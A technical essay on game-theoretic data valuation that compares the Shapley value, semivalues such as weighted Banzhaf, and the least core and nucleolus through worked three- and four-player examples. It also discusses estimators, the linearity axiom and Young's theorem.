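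For larger training sets, they tried 21 values of t on each dataset instead of using the formula. Their main tables cover 20 datasets, most with 1,000 training examples, and ten random seeds. A t below 1/2 gave the most consistent rankings on 16 datasets, a t above 1/2 on three, and the Banzhaf value itself (t = 1/2) on one.

A consistent ranking can still be a poor one, as Li and Yu acknowledge. On one dataset, the most consistent score used t = 0, which judges each example by a model trained on that example alone. Its rank correlation between seeds was 0.997, but t = 0.05 was better at finding wrong labels. Li and Yu also flipped 20 per cent of the labels across all 20 datasets, and t = 0.05 was best at finding the flipped labels on 13 of them. With 1,000 examples, t = 0.05 trains on about 50 on average, and Beta(16,1) on about 59. Kwon and Zou had also found that small training sets worked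 better for this task.

These comparisons overstate the advantage of weighted Banzhaf values. Li and Yu report the best of 21 settings for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results. They also used different estimators for different semivalues. Each semivalue that needed sampling was allowed 400,000 trained models, and every weighted Banzhaf score could use all of them. They estimated the Shapley value from random orders of arrival, which with 1,000 examples gave each one only about 400 marginal contributions. The Shapley value's rank correlation between seeds never exceeded 0.33, but much of this instability may have come from the estimator.

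### Estimators and comparisons since 2025

Newer estimators reuse every sampled coalition for any semivalue. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit a simple function f to the sampled worths. By linearity, a player's score in v is the sum of its scores in f and in v − f. The scores in f are easy to compute exactly if f is a linear function or a set of decision trees, so they need sampling only to estimate the scores in v − f.

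In Game A, let f give each coalition the sum of what its members are worth alone. The remainder v − f is then 6 for the pair of examples 1 and 2, −6 for all three examples, and 0 for every other coalition. Example 3 has a Banzhaf value of 6 in f and −3 in the remainder, which add up to the correct value of 3. The estimator then averages numbers between −6 and 6 instead of worths of up to 30. To keep the estimate unbiased, Witter and colleagues fit f on some of the samples and estimate the remainder from others.

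The tests covered 12 semivalues, with 40 evaluations per player. The version with decision trees had an average error 390 times lower than that of the best earlier estimator. Its relative squared error was 0.000089 for the Shapley value and 0.000062 for the Banzhaf value, so the Banzhaf value was no longer much easier to estimate. However, the players were input features, and there was no training noise. The games came from random forests, which decision trees can approximate unusually well. With very small budgets, the tree version did worse than an older regression method. If the players were 1,000 training examples, 40 evaluations per player would still mean training 40,000 models.

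*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* shows that many estimators that look different have the same main source of error. This error depends on which coalitions they sample and how well a surrogate, such as the function f above, approximates v. Even estimators that don't fit a surrogate use one implicitly. Wang and Jia's estimator, for example, in effect uses the average worth of coalitions that include a given player and the average worth of those that don't. The paper's method, EASE, uses a pilot sample to choose both the surrogate and the coalitions to sample next. With the same number of evaluations, it had a lower mean squared error than existing estimators.

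Other work reduces or avoids training. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* adapts its exact algorithms to other semivalues by replacing the Shapley weights. *DUPRE* (2025) predicts the worth of some coalitions instead of training models on them. Tamine and colleagues train a language model once on each source of preference data. Under exact optimisation, the sources' changes to the log-probabilities of answers add up, apart from a constant for each prompt. They can therefore reconstruct the model for every combination of sources, so ten sources require ten training runs instead of 1,023. The resulting worths can be used for any semivalue, but computing exact scores still requires evaluating every coalition.

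Better estimators have made the amount of computation less of a reason to prefer one semivalue over another, but recent comparisons have not found one that is best in general. Li and colleagues ranked the input features of tree models on 12 datasets. They added features from the highest score downwards and summed the model's output after each step. On eight datasets, the Banzhaf value did better than the best of ten Beta Shapley variants, including the Shapley value, though most of the differences were small. They computed these semivalues exactly, so the Banzhaf value's lead didn't come from resistance to noise. The results may not carry over from features to training examples, and they also depend on the choice of utility function, the subject of *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025).

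Changing the size weights may not help with data selection at all. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines why choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values sometimes works no better than choosing at random. Suppose a training set has two near-identical photographs of a dog and two of a cat, and each animal adds 12 points to the model's score once at least one of its photographs is present. The four photographs play equivalent roles, so every semivalue gives them the same value, even though a dog and a cat together add 24 points and two dogs add only 12.

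Tian and colleagues' remedy is to keep separate scores for different test items, then select examples one at a time, giving less credit for improving items that the chosen examples already cover. In the example, once a dog photograph is in the set, a cat photograph counts for more than the other dog photograph. They report that this substantially improves selection with both the Shapley value and other semivalues.

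## Arguments for and against the linearity axiom

Linearity requires scores to add up across games. Every semivalue satisfies it, so dropping efficiency does not remove the axiom. The usual defence of linearity starts from how people measure a model's performance.

### Adding scores across test examples

Most performance measures add up a loss over the examples in a test set. Ghorbani and Zou treat each test example as its own game, in which v(S) is how well a model trained on S does on that example. They expect a training photograph's value for predicting two test examples to be the sum of its values for predicting each one.

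The Shapley values are 11, 11 and 2 in Game A and 6, 0 and 6 in Game B. If we add the games together, the grand coalition is worth 36 and the Shapley values are 17, 11 and 8. These are twice the earlier figures for the whole test set, which averaged the two halves. The score of 8 for example 3 therefore consists of 2 from the first half of the test and 6 from the second. Under the egalitarian least core, which is not linear, example 3 scores 0 and 6 on the halves but 9 on their sum, so its score can't be broken down this way.

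Linearity also has practical advantages. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* points out that people can compute the scores for several models in parallel and then combine them into one. Witter and colleagues' estimator also relies on linearity. When training is noisy, the average of a linear rule's scores over many runs equals the scores of the averaged game, so errors that average out to zero in the accuracies also average out to zero in the scores. Under a nonlinear rule, the same errors can bias a score.

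The argument from test examples applies only to measures that are sums or averages over the test set, such as accuracy. The F1 score is neither, so it can't be written as a sum of games, one for each test example.

### Objections to the usual defence

The defence assumes a separate game for each test example, whose scores are then added. Yan and Procaccia (2021) argue in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* that this is unnecessary, because one can define a single game on the whole test set from the start.

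This is a good answer for someone with one fixed test set who only wants a ranking. It is less convincing when money is involved, because someone has to decide what counts as the whole test. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example uses the egalitarian least core to divide the $1,800 owed for the whole test set. If the buyer pays for the whole set at once, the second and third suppliers get $450 each. If the buyer pays for the two halves separately at $50 a point, the second supplier gets $600 and the third gets $300. Both suppliers therefore have a reason, unrelated to the quality of their data, to argue about how to divide the test.

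Yan and Procaccia note that the core satisfies a kind of approximate linearity. The excess of a coalition is its worth minus what its members receive. If no coalition has an excess above e₁ in one game or above e₂ in another, adding the payoffs from the two games leaves no excess above e₁ + e₂ in the summed game. The largest excesses in Games A and B are 6 and 0, and the summed payoffs of 18, 12 and 6 leave an excess of 6 for the pair of examples 1 and 3. But this limits only the excess, not how much the scores can change. The least core of the summed game lowers the largest excess to 3 by changing two of the three scores by 3 points.

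Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) raise a more general doubt in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They write that the sum of two games is not especially meaningful, and cite a textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein that describes additivity as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. Their players are a model's input features, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The doubt has less force when the players are training data, because a test set is a collection of items whose results people add up.

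Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that multiplies its features together. The features are independent and each averages 0, so the expected prediction is 0 unless all of them are known. If three features have the values 1, 2 and 10, the prediction is 20 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 6⅔, despite their different sizes. Symmetry and efficiency alone force this equal split, because the features are interchangeable in this game, so the example is a fair complaint about the Shapley value but not about linearity. Linearity only carries such equal splits over to other games, like Game A, where it makes all three examples share the 12-point shortfall.

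Kumar and colleagues also concede that giving up additivity can be worse than keeping it. For example, suppose a model predicts 3 times one feature plus another, where both features average 0 and both equal 1 in the case at hand. The Shapley values are 3 and 1, as most people would expect. Kumar and colleagues describe a nonlinear rule that gives 0 to features that never matter and splits the total equally among the others, which here gives 2 and 2. They conclude that additivity seems necessary to say anything meaningful about even an additive model.

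That conclusion is too strong. The first feature adds 3 to every coalition and the second adds 1, so the dummy player axiom by itself requires scores of 3 and 1. Kumar and colleagues assume only the weaker null player axiom, which no longer implies the dummy player axiom once linearity is dropped. Li and colleagues prove that the egalitarian least core satisfies the dummy player axiom, so it scores additive models correctly without being linear.

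### Young's theorem

There is a better argument for the Shapley value that doesn't mention sums of games at all. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, replaced both additivity and the dummy player axiom with a condition usually called strong monotonicity. It compares two games, v and w, with the same players. Suppose that, for every coalition S that lacks player i,

v(S with i) − v(S) ≥ w(S with i) − w(S)

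Strong monotonicity then requires φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w). That is, if a game changes so that a player adds at least as much as before to every coalition, that player's score must not fall. (The monotonicity axiom for semivalues is much weaker, because it concerns a single game and only rules out negative scores for players who never lower a coalition's value.) Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

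If player i adds the same amounts in both games, the condition applies in both directions, so i's score must be the same in both. This consequence, called marginality, means that a player's score depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value (2023)* notes that marginality is enough for the theorem. Khmelnitskaya used the same condition to characterize the random-order values.

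A proof in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) shows how marginality can replace linearity. The method is to look for another game in which one player's contributions are unchanged but more of the players are interchangeable. In Game A, example 3 adds 6 to the empty coalition, 6 to either single example and −6 to the pair. It adds the same amounts in a game where each example alone is worth 6, each pair 12 and all three together 6. All three examples are interchangeable in that game, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 2. Because example 3's contributions are the same in both games, marginality gives it 2 in Game A as well. Examples 1 and 2 are interchangeable in Game A, so they split the remaining 22 points equally, 11 each.

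No two examples are interchangeable in the sum of Games A and B, so it takes more steps:

- Example 2 adds nothing in Game B, so its contributions in the sum are the same as in Game A. By marginality it gets 11.
- Example 3 makes the same contributions in the sum as in a game with v(1) = v(3) = 6, v(2) = 12, v(12) = v(23) = 18 and v(13) = v(123) = 24. Examples 1 and 3 are interchangeable in this intermediate game.
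- In the intermediate game, example 2 adds 12 to the empty coalition and to either other example, and 0 to both together. It does the same in a game where single examples are worth 12 and all larger coalitions are worth 24. Everyone gets 8 there, so example 2 gets 8 in the intermediate game, and examples 1 and 3 split the remaining 16.
- Example 3 therefore gets 8 in the sum, which leaves 36 − 11 − 8 = 17 for example 1.

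The scores are 17, 11 and 8, which are the sums of the scores from the two games, although we did not assume at any step that scores are additive.

Pintér shows that the argument also works within several narrower classes of games. One is the class of concave games, in which a player's contribution never grows as the coalition gets larger, a reasonable description of many training sets. Another is the class of strictly monotone games, in which every extra player raises a coalition's worth. Shapley's own axioms don't single out his value in that class. Its games have no null players, so the null player axiom excludes nothing and equal division also satisfies the axioms.

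### What rejecting linearity commits one to

By Young's theorem, any rule other than the Shapley value that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must also violate marginality. Under such a rule, some player gets different scores in two games despite adding the same amount to each coalition in both.

The egalitarian least core, for instance, gives example 2 a score of 12 in Game A. If we add the test items of Game B, for which example 2 is useless, the total gain rises from 24 to 36 and example 2's contributions don't change, but its score drops to 9. If example 2 also added one extra point to every coalition it joins, its score would be 10. A supplier would find it hard to accept a lower score than in Game A for an example that now adds more to every coalition than it did there.

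*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* mentions that strong monotonicity deters players from deliberately underperforming. For example, a supplier can't earn more by blurring a photograph so that it adds less to every coalition.

Defenders of the core can reply that example 2's score ought to fall. Examples 1 and 3 are worth 30 points together in the summed game, up from 18 in Game A, and a rule that tries to leave no group badly underpaid has to give them more at another example's expense. The core also conflicts with a weaker condition, coalitional monotonicity, which requires only that no member of a coalition gets less when that coalition's worth rises and all other worths stay the same. Young showed that with five or more players, no rule that always picks a payoff in the core can satisfy this condition. *Core and monotonic allocation methods (1998)* extends the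 result to four players and finds infinitely many rules that meet both requirements for three. So with any realistic number of examples, a rule that guarantees core payoffs will sometimes cut a player's score because a coalition containing that player has become more valuable.

Young's theorem needs efficiency, which many people who score training data have already dropped. Without efficiency, a nonlinear rule can be strongly monotonic. One such rule scores each example by the median of its contributions to all the coalitions that don't include it. Raising some of these contributions can't lower their median, and the rule also satisfies symmetry and the dummy player axiom. It isn't linear, because it gives example 3 a score of 6 in Game A, 6 in Game B and 6 in their sum, where linearity would require 12. Young's theorem is therefore no reason for someone who wants only a ranking to insist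 on linearity.

### Different games with the same Shapley values

With n players, a game consists of 2ⁿ − 1 worths, and a value reduces these to n scores, so many different games must share the same scores. If the value is linear, adding a game in which everyone scores 0 to any other game leaves the scores unchanged.

For the Shapley value, any coalition T with at least two members gives such a game, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains exactly one member of T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null players, the members of T are interchangeable, and the grand coalition is worth 0, so everyone gets 0. Li and colleagues use the fact that every game with Shapley values of 0 is a combination of games of this kind.

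For example, let T contain examples 1 and 2, multiply the game by 18 and add it to Game A. The result is:

- v(1) = 30, v(2) = 30, v(3) = 6
- v(12) = 30, v(13) = 36, v(23) = 36
- v(123) = 24

The Shapley values are still 11, 11 and 2, but examples 1 and 2, which complemented each other in Game A, are now as redundant as the two photographs of the dog. Someone who can choose only two examples should choose 1 and 2 in Game A, but example 3 and either 1 or 2 in this game.

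Li and colleagues score a ranking by adding the players one at a time from the top down and summing the coalition's worth at each step. In Game A, the ranking 1, 2, 3 scores 12 + 30 + 24 = 66, the highest possible total. In the altered game it scores 84, while 1, 3, 2 scores 90. Their theorem generalizes this to any game with three or more players. The possible rankings can be divided into at least two groups so that, for any starting game and any of the groups, we can change the game without changing its Shapley values and put every best ranking in that group. With four or more players, the construction in their proof can make any chosen ranking the only best one.

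The theorem is a limited guide to practice. The change may have to be very large compared with the original worths, and there may be no training set that would produce the resulting game. The theorem also doesn't show that nonlinear rules do better, because any rule whose scores vary continuously with the worths must give the same scores to some different games. For instance, the egalitarian least core gives Game A the same scores as a game in which the examples always add 12, 12 and 0.

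Linearity itself does impose a limit, though, because no linear rule can identify the best rankings in every game. With three players, a linear rule turns the worths of seven coalitions into three scores, so the games in which everyone scores 0 form a space of at least four dimensions. All rankings are equally good only in games where a coalition's worth depends just on its size, and these games form a space of three dimensions. So in some games everyone scores 0 although some rankings are better than others. The difference between the two dimensions grows with more players. A nonlinear rule could in principle identify the best rankings by trying every one, but this is infeasible for a real training set.

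### Two good rankings that add up to the worst one

Li and colleagues also give an example aimed at the practice of adding scores across games. They chose two four-player games by random search, with worths between −10 and 10. The Shapley values, rounded, are:

| Game | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Ranking | Sum of worths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −5 | −3.67 | −0.33 | 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 (the best) |
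| Second | 5.25 | 0.42 | −2.42 | −3.25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 (the best) |
| Sum of both | 0.25 | −3.25 | −2.75 | −1.25 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30 (the worst) |

The Shapley value produces the best of the 24 possible rankings in each game, but the worst ranking in the sum of the games. The best ranking in the sum is 4, 2, 1, 3, with a total of 0.

The problem comes from players 1 and 4, who have the two highest Shapley values in the summed game but are worth −16 together, less than any other coalition. A ranking by individual scores puts them next to each other because the scores don't reflect how badly they combine. Li and colleagues say that they found the example instantly and that many others exist, so it is not rare among random games. But random worths vary far more than accuracy usually does when someone adds a training example. The example shows that good rankings on separate tests don't guarantee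 a good ranking on the combined test, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real data.

### Games that no semivalue can tell apart

Computing several semivalues gets around these problems when there are three players. For example, Game A and the altered version have the same Shapley values, but leave-one-out gives example 1 a score of 6 in the first and −12 in the second. With four or more players, this approach can fail. In Fried's game, described earlier, every semivalue gives all four players 0.

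If the players in that game are placed at the corners of a square in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the pair dividends along its sides alternate between 1 (for 12 and 34) and −1 (for 24 and 13). Fried proves that a semivalue depends only on each player's total dividend at each coalition size, and in this game every total is 0.

With three players, the pair dividends can cancel for every player only if all three are 0. Cancellation requires d₁₂ = −d₁₃, d₁₂ = −d₂₃ and d₁₃ = −d₂₃. The first two equations give d₁₃ = d₂₃, so by the third both are 0, and so is d₁₂.

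The effect can be large in an otherwise ordinary training set. Suppose each of four photographs adds 10 points of accuracy, and add 6 times Fried's game. Single photographs are still worth 10, any three are worth 30, and all four are worth 40. But the pairs now differ:

- 12 and 34 are worth 26
- 14 and 23 are worth 20
- 13 and 24 are worth 14

Adding a photograph never lowers accuracy, and every semivalue gives each of the four photographs a score of 10. A buyer who can afford two might gain 26 points or only 14, depending on the pair, and no semivalue would help in choosing the better pair.

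The totals also explain why semivalues determine only n² − n + 1 independent numbers. There are n totals for each coalition size from 1 to n − 1, but only one for size n, since everyone belongs to the grand coalition. This makes n(n − 1) + 1 in all:

| Players | Numbers that semivalues determine | Numbers in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 13 | 15 |
| 10 | 91 | 1,023 |

Fried also asked how much this matters in well-known games. He divides a game's list of worths into a part that affects semivalues and a perpendicular part that doesn't, and defines the game's visibility as the first part's share of the sum of squares. For ten players, visibility averages 0.089 in random games, but it is 0.946 in a glove market with five gloves of each kind and 0.982 in a classic model of dividing a bankrupt estate. He suggests that the Shapley value earned its reputation on games that happened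 to suit it, and that data markets may suit it less, but he didn't measure any data markets. Training sets may well have high visibility, because accuracy often depends heavily on the amount of data, and a game that depends only on coalition size has a visibility of exactly 1. But the part that doesn't affect semivalues can matter even when visibility is high. The game with four photographs has a visibility of about 0.98, and the other 2 per cent determines which pair to buy.

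The same limitation allows manipulation. It takes at least four suppliers to change which of their datasets complement one another without changing anyone's payment under any semivalue, or six if the payments also depend on interactions between pairs. *What Multichoice Values Cannot See (2026)* studies games in which players can take part to different degrees instead of being either in or out. With three levels of participation, three players are enough.

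Fried attributes the loss to symmetry rather than linearity. His main evidence is that the weighted Shapley values, which are all linear, together determine the whole game. These values divide each dividend in proportion to the players' weights. Fried chooses weights for which no two coalitions containing player i have the same total. As he varies these weights, player i's share of each dividend changes differently, so he can use the values to work out each dividend.

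This result concerns a whole family of rules, whereas Li and colleagues' theorem concerns a single rule, which loses information with or without symmetry. For ten players, recovering the game would take at least 114 different sets of weights, since each set gives only ten scores, which add up to the same total for every set. Computing the scores exactly would generally require already knowing all 1,023 worths.

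## The least core: a stable division that is not linear

The least core is the nonlinear rule that has attracted the most interest from people who score training data. It starts from the requirement that no coalition should receive much less than it is worth.

### The core

The core of a game is the set of payoffs that sum to v(N) and give every coalition at least its worth. Equivalently, no coalition has a positive excess, which is its worth minus its total payoff. When the worths are sums of money, any payoff outside the core leaves some group that could earn more on its own, so economists call core payoffs stable.

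In Shapley's glove game, the only core payoff gives the owner of the right glove the whole dollar, as a competitive market would. In Game B, the core contains every payoff that gives example 2 nothing and splits the 12 points between examples 1 and 3, from (12, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 12).

Game A has an empty core. Examples 1 and 2 are worth 30 points as a pair and example 3 is worth 6 alone, so a division in the core would have to hand out at least 36 points, and there are only 24. In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently proved a theorem that turns this kind of count into an exact test. Suppose each coalition has a weight of at least 0, and for every player the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. The core is empty exactly when some choice of such weights makes the weighted sum of the worths greater than v(N). In Game A, a weight of 1 on the pair 12 and on example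 3, and 0 on every other coalition, gives a sum of 36, which is greater than 24.

Most training sets will fail this test too, because of diminishing returns. If no example adds more to a coalition than it is worth alone, the examples' individual worths sum to at least v(N), and the core is empty unless that sum equals v(N). The two photographs of the dog are worth 12 points each and 12 together, so no division of those 12 points can give each photograph 12.

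### The least core as a linear program

When the core is empty, one can still make the largest excess as small as possible. The payoffs that achieve this form the least core. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Shapley and Martin Shubik and to Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1977), in *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*, whose journal version appeared in 1979. The least core is the solution of a linear program with n + 1 unknowns, the scores x₁ to xₙ and a number e:

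minimise e, subject to

x₁ + … + xₙ = v(N)

(total paid to S) + e ≥ v(S), for every coalition S

Yan and Procaccia describe the smallest possible e as a subsidy. If every coalition received that much extra, none would have a reason to leave.

Game A is small enough to solve by hand:

- The pair 12 must get at least 30 − e. Since all three examples get 24, example 3 gets at most e − 6.
- Example 3 must also get at least 6 − e. Both conditions can hold only if e is at least 6, and when e = 6, example 3 gets exactly 0.
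- The pairs 13 and 23 must then get at least 18 − 6 = 12 each. Example 3 contributes nothing to these totals, so examples 1 and 2 need 12 each, which uses up all 24 points.

The only solution is (12, 12, 0), with a largest excess of 6. Under the Shapley values (11, 11, 2), players 1 and 2 together get 8 points less than their coalition's value.

Examples 1 and 2 are worth 30 points as a pair, but there are only 24 points to divide, so even the best division leaves their suppliers with 6 points less than they could earn on their own. "Stable" is therefore too strong a word here. A buyer in this position would do better to drop example 3 than to look for a fairer split.

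### Why linearity fails

Adding Games A and B gives

- v(1) = 12, v(2) = 12, v(3) = 6
- v(12) = 30, v(13) = 30, v(23) = 18
- v(123) = 36

The pair 13 and example 2 are together worth 42 points, 6 more than there are to share, so e must be at least 3. When e = 3, example 2 gets exactly 9 points and the other two share 27. The pair 23 must get at least 15, so example 3 gets at least 6. The pair 12 must get at least 27, so example 3 gets at most 9. The other constraints don't narrow the range further, so the least core consists of the payoffs (27 − t, 9, t) with t between 6 and 9.

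For the sum of Games A and B, the egalitarian least core, which is the least-core payoff with the smallest sum of squares, is (18, 9, 9), but linearity requires (18, 12, 6). No other way of picking a payoff from the least core would satisfy linearity, because every payoff in it gives example 2 a score of 12 in Game A, 0 in Game B and 9 in the sum.

The program depends on the coalitions that are hardest to satisfy, and these change when games are added. The pair 12 is one of them in Game A, but the pair 13 replaces it in the sum of the games.

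### Dropping linearity is not enough

Dropping efficiency from the Shapley axioms gives the family of semivalues, but dropping linearity leaves far too many rules to single out the least core. The remaining axioms, efficiency, symmetry and the dummy player axiom, each concern one game at a time, so if two rules satisfy them, so does any rule that uses one for some games and the other for the rest. The average of the two rules also satisfies them. For example, averaging the Shapley value and the egalitarian least core gives 11.5, 11.5 and 1 in Game A, with an excess of 7 for the pair 12.

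The least core is based on a separate requirement, that no coalition be badly underpaid. Yan and Procaccia argue that this requirement matters more than linearity when scores are meant as payments, since suppliers who get less than their market value may withdraw. They also cite behavioural studies in which the core predicted how people in markets divided money, while the Shapley value had weaker support. These are good reasons to use the least core in a data market where suppliers can form groups, but they matter little to someone looking for mislabelled photographs in a folder, because no one can withdraw.

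The egalitarian least core satisfies all the usual axioms except linearity, as Li and colleagues proved in 2026. To prove the dummy player axiom, they suppose that a player adds c to every coalition but gets less than c. Any coalition is then more underpaid with this player than without, so the most underpaid coalitions all contain the player. Moving a little from everyone else to this player would lower the largest excess, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as small as possible. If the player gets more than c, the most underpaid coalitions all lack the player, and the same argument works in reverse. The argument applies to every payoff in the least core, so they all give example 2 nothing in Game B.

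The least core needs a selection rule to satisfy symmetry. In Game B, it contains the payoff (12, 0, 0) even though examples 1 and 3 are interchangeable. The egalitarian choice satisfies symmetry because averaging two interchangeable players' unequal scores never raises the largest excess and always lowers the sum of squares.

### Choosing one payoff

The best-known alternative to the egalitarian choice is the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969. It minimises the largest excess, then the second largest, and so on until one payoff is left. In the sum of Games A and B, example 2 and the pair 13 always have an excess of 3. The next coalitions to consider are the pair 12, with an excess of t − 6, and the pair 23, with 9 − t. The larger of these is smallest at t = 7.5, so the nucleolus is (19.5, 9, 7.5). The egalitarian payoff has t = 9, which brings the individual scores closer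 together but leaves the pair 12 with an excess of 3.

*Comparing the nucleolus and the Shapley value of 3-player transferable utility games* (Dehez and Pacini, 2025) gives explicit formulas for three players. Some definitions of the nucleolus require every player to get at least what they are worth alone, which is impossible in Game A, where the three examples are worth 30 points separately. *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) leaves out this requirement, and its version always lies in the least core.

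According to Iñarra and colleagues, Sobolev proved in 1975 that the nucleolus is the only single-payoff rule that satisfies three axioms. The first two are mild. One is that players' names don't affect the payoffs. The other is that rescaling the worths rescales the payoffs by the same factor, and a fixed bonus given to a player is added to that player's payoff alone. The third axiom concerns what happens when some players take their payoffs and leave.

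Suppose we remove example 2 from the summed game and fix its score at 9 points. Examples 1 and 3 then share the other 27, and either can still be combined with example 2 if we subtract 9 points for it. In this smaller game, example 1 is worth 30 − 9 = 21, since this is more than the 12 it is worth alone, and example 3 is worth 18 − 9 = 9. These values add up to 3 more than 27, so the nucleolus subtracts 1.5 from each and gives 19.5 and 7.5, the same scores as before. The egalitarian least core also gives 19.5 and 7.5 here, but it gave 18 and 9 in the original game, so it lacks the third property.

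Including the empty coalition as a constraint can change the selected payoff. Yan and Procaccia include it, which stops e from falling below 0. Li and colleagues do the same, and one of their examples is a two-player game with v(1) = −1, v(2) = −2 and v(12) = 0. The core isn't empty here, so e = 0 and the egalitarian choice is (0, 0), although player 2 does more harm alone. Without the empty coalition, e can fall to −1.5, and the only solution is (0.5, −0.5), which is also the Shapley value.

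### Players that do harm only in good company

The choice of payoff matters a great deal in a six-player game from *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026). Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any coalition, and two distractors add 5 each. A coalition that contains all four useful players and neither distractor also gets a bonus of 60. The useful players are therefore worth 100 together, but the grand coalition is worth only 50 because it doesn't get the bonus.

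| Rule | Useful players | Distractors | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7, 9, 13, 15 | 3, 3 | 56 |
| Least core, as the solver returned it | 6, 8, 12, 44 | 5, −25 | 30 |
| Egalitarian least core | 17.5, 17.5, 17.5, 17.5 | −10, −10 | 30 |
| Nucleolus | 13.5, 15.5, 19.5, 21.5 | −10, −10 | 30 |

All three least-core payoffs have the same largest excess, but only the nucleolus both gives each distractor a negative score and preserves the order of the useful players. Someone who uses whichever payoff the software returns would conclude that one distractor is helpful and another, identical distractor is very harmful.

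Changing the size weights of a semivalue would not identify the distractors as harmful. If each other player is present with chance t, a distractor's expected contribution is 5 − 60t⁴(1 − t), which is above 0 for every t, so every semivalue that works for any number of players, including leave-one-out, gives both distractors positive scores. Removing both raises the total from 50 to 100, but once one is present, the bonus is already lost and the other only adds 5.

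With a single harmful player, the weights do matter. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) proves that moving a semivalue's weight towards larger coalitions brings its scores for such players closer to the least core's. Example 3 in Game A has a weighted Banzhaf value of 6 − 12t², compared with 0 in the least core. The paper warns against moving too much weight, because a semivalue concentrated on large coalitions gives little weight to the good a player does in small ones.

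### The entropic least core

The usual way to compute the nucleolus is to solve a series of linear programs, each with a constraint for every coalition. Kera and colleagues propose a smoother problem, the entropic least core. Instead of the largest excess, it minimises

η × log(the sum, over all coalitions S except the empty and grand ones, of exp(excess of S / η))

among efficient payoffs, where η is a positive number called the temperature. This quantity is never below the largest excess, and exceeds it by at most η × log(2ⁿ − 2). For each η exactly one payoff minimises it, so there are no ties to break. As η falls towards 0, that payoff approaches the nucleolus. In the sum of Games A and B, it is about (18.7, 9.6, 7.7) when η = 3 and (19.4, 9.1, 7.5) when η = 1.

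The computation starts from an equal division. At each step, it weights every coalition by exp(excess/η), so that coalitions whose total scores fall furthest short of their value count most. For each player, it then finds the share of the total weight on coalitions that include that player. It raises the scores of players with above-average shares and lowers the others, keeping the total fixed. The temperature η falls in nine stages from 1 to 0.002.

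In a game with 16 input features as players, computing the entropic least core took 5.4 seconds on average. The older method took about 36 minutes in the runs that finished, and half of its runs did not finish within an hour. The two methods gave nearly identical payoffs. But both need the worth of every coalition, and Kera and colleagues' largest games, with 18 players, have 262,142 coalitions. When the players are pieces of training data, someone must first train a model on each coalition, and the entropic least core speeds up only the arithmetic that follows. It is therefore an option for a handful of datasets with different owners, but not for hundreds of individual photographs.

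### Solving the program on a sample

For larger games, Yan and Procaccia draw coalitions at random and solve the linear program with only their constraints. They call a payoff δ-probable if a randomly drawn coalition has an excess above the true minimum e with probability at most δ. They prove that the sampled program produces such a payoff with probability at least 1 − Δ when the number of coalitions is of the order of

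(n + log(1/Δ))/δ²

For 1,000 examples and δ = Δ = 0.05, this comes to about 400,000 trained models before any constant factor. The proof uses the fact that leaving out constraints cannot raise the smallest possible e, so the sampled program never allows a larger excess on the coalitions it includes than the full program does.

A second theorem also tolerates an extra excess of ε, and the number of coalitions then grows only with the logarithm of n:

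τ² × (log n + log(1/Δ))/(ε²δ²)

τ is the ratio of the largest worth to the smallest worth of any nonempty coalition. For two classes, Yan and Procaccia take τ to be at most 2, since random guessing is right half the time. Ignoring constant factors, with ε = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, the second formula is smaller than the first only when there are more than about 20,000 examples.

The bound on τ also requires v(S) to be raw accuracy. If v(S) is the gain over guessing, some coalitions are worth almost nothing and τ can be very large, and in Game B it is infinite. But using raw accuracies while leaving the empty coalition at 0 is the baseline error described earlier, and it also distorts the least core. In Game A, it changes the scores from 12, 12 and 0 to 26.7, 26.7 and 20.7.

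With 20 players and δ = 1 per cent, a payoff can meet the "probable" definition even if more than 10,000 coalitions have excesses above the minimum, and the first theorem does not limit how far above. Neither theorem guarantees that the scores are close to any payoff in the least core. Suppose the sample for Game A includes every coalition except the pair 12. The program then gives (9, 9, 6) with e = 3. This payoff satisfies the definition for δ = 1/8, because only one of the eight coalitions, the pair 12, has an excess above 6. But that pair is now underpaid by 12 points, and example 3's score has risen from 0 to 6.

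Kera and colleagues found the same weakness in 60 artificial games with 10 or 14 players. They measured how well each rule ranked the distractors below everyone else, with 1 as a perfect score. With all coalitions, the egalitarian and entropic least cores both scored 1 and the Shapley value 0.79. With a random tenth of the coalitions, the egalitarian least core fell to 0.88, the entropic to 0.86 and the Shapley value to 0.55. The least core still identified the useful players almost perfectly, but a sample can easily miss harm that appears in only a few coalitions. These games were designed to contain distractors, which favours the least core. Yet with all coalitions, the Shapley value always ordered the distractors correctly by harm, while the egalitarian least core ordered only a third of pairs correctly, counting ties as errors.

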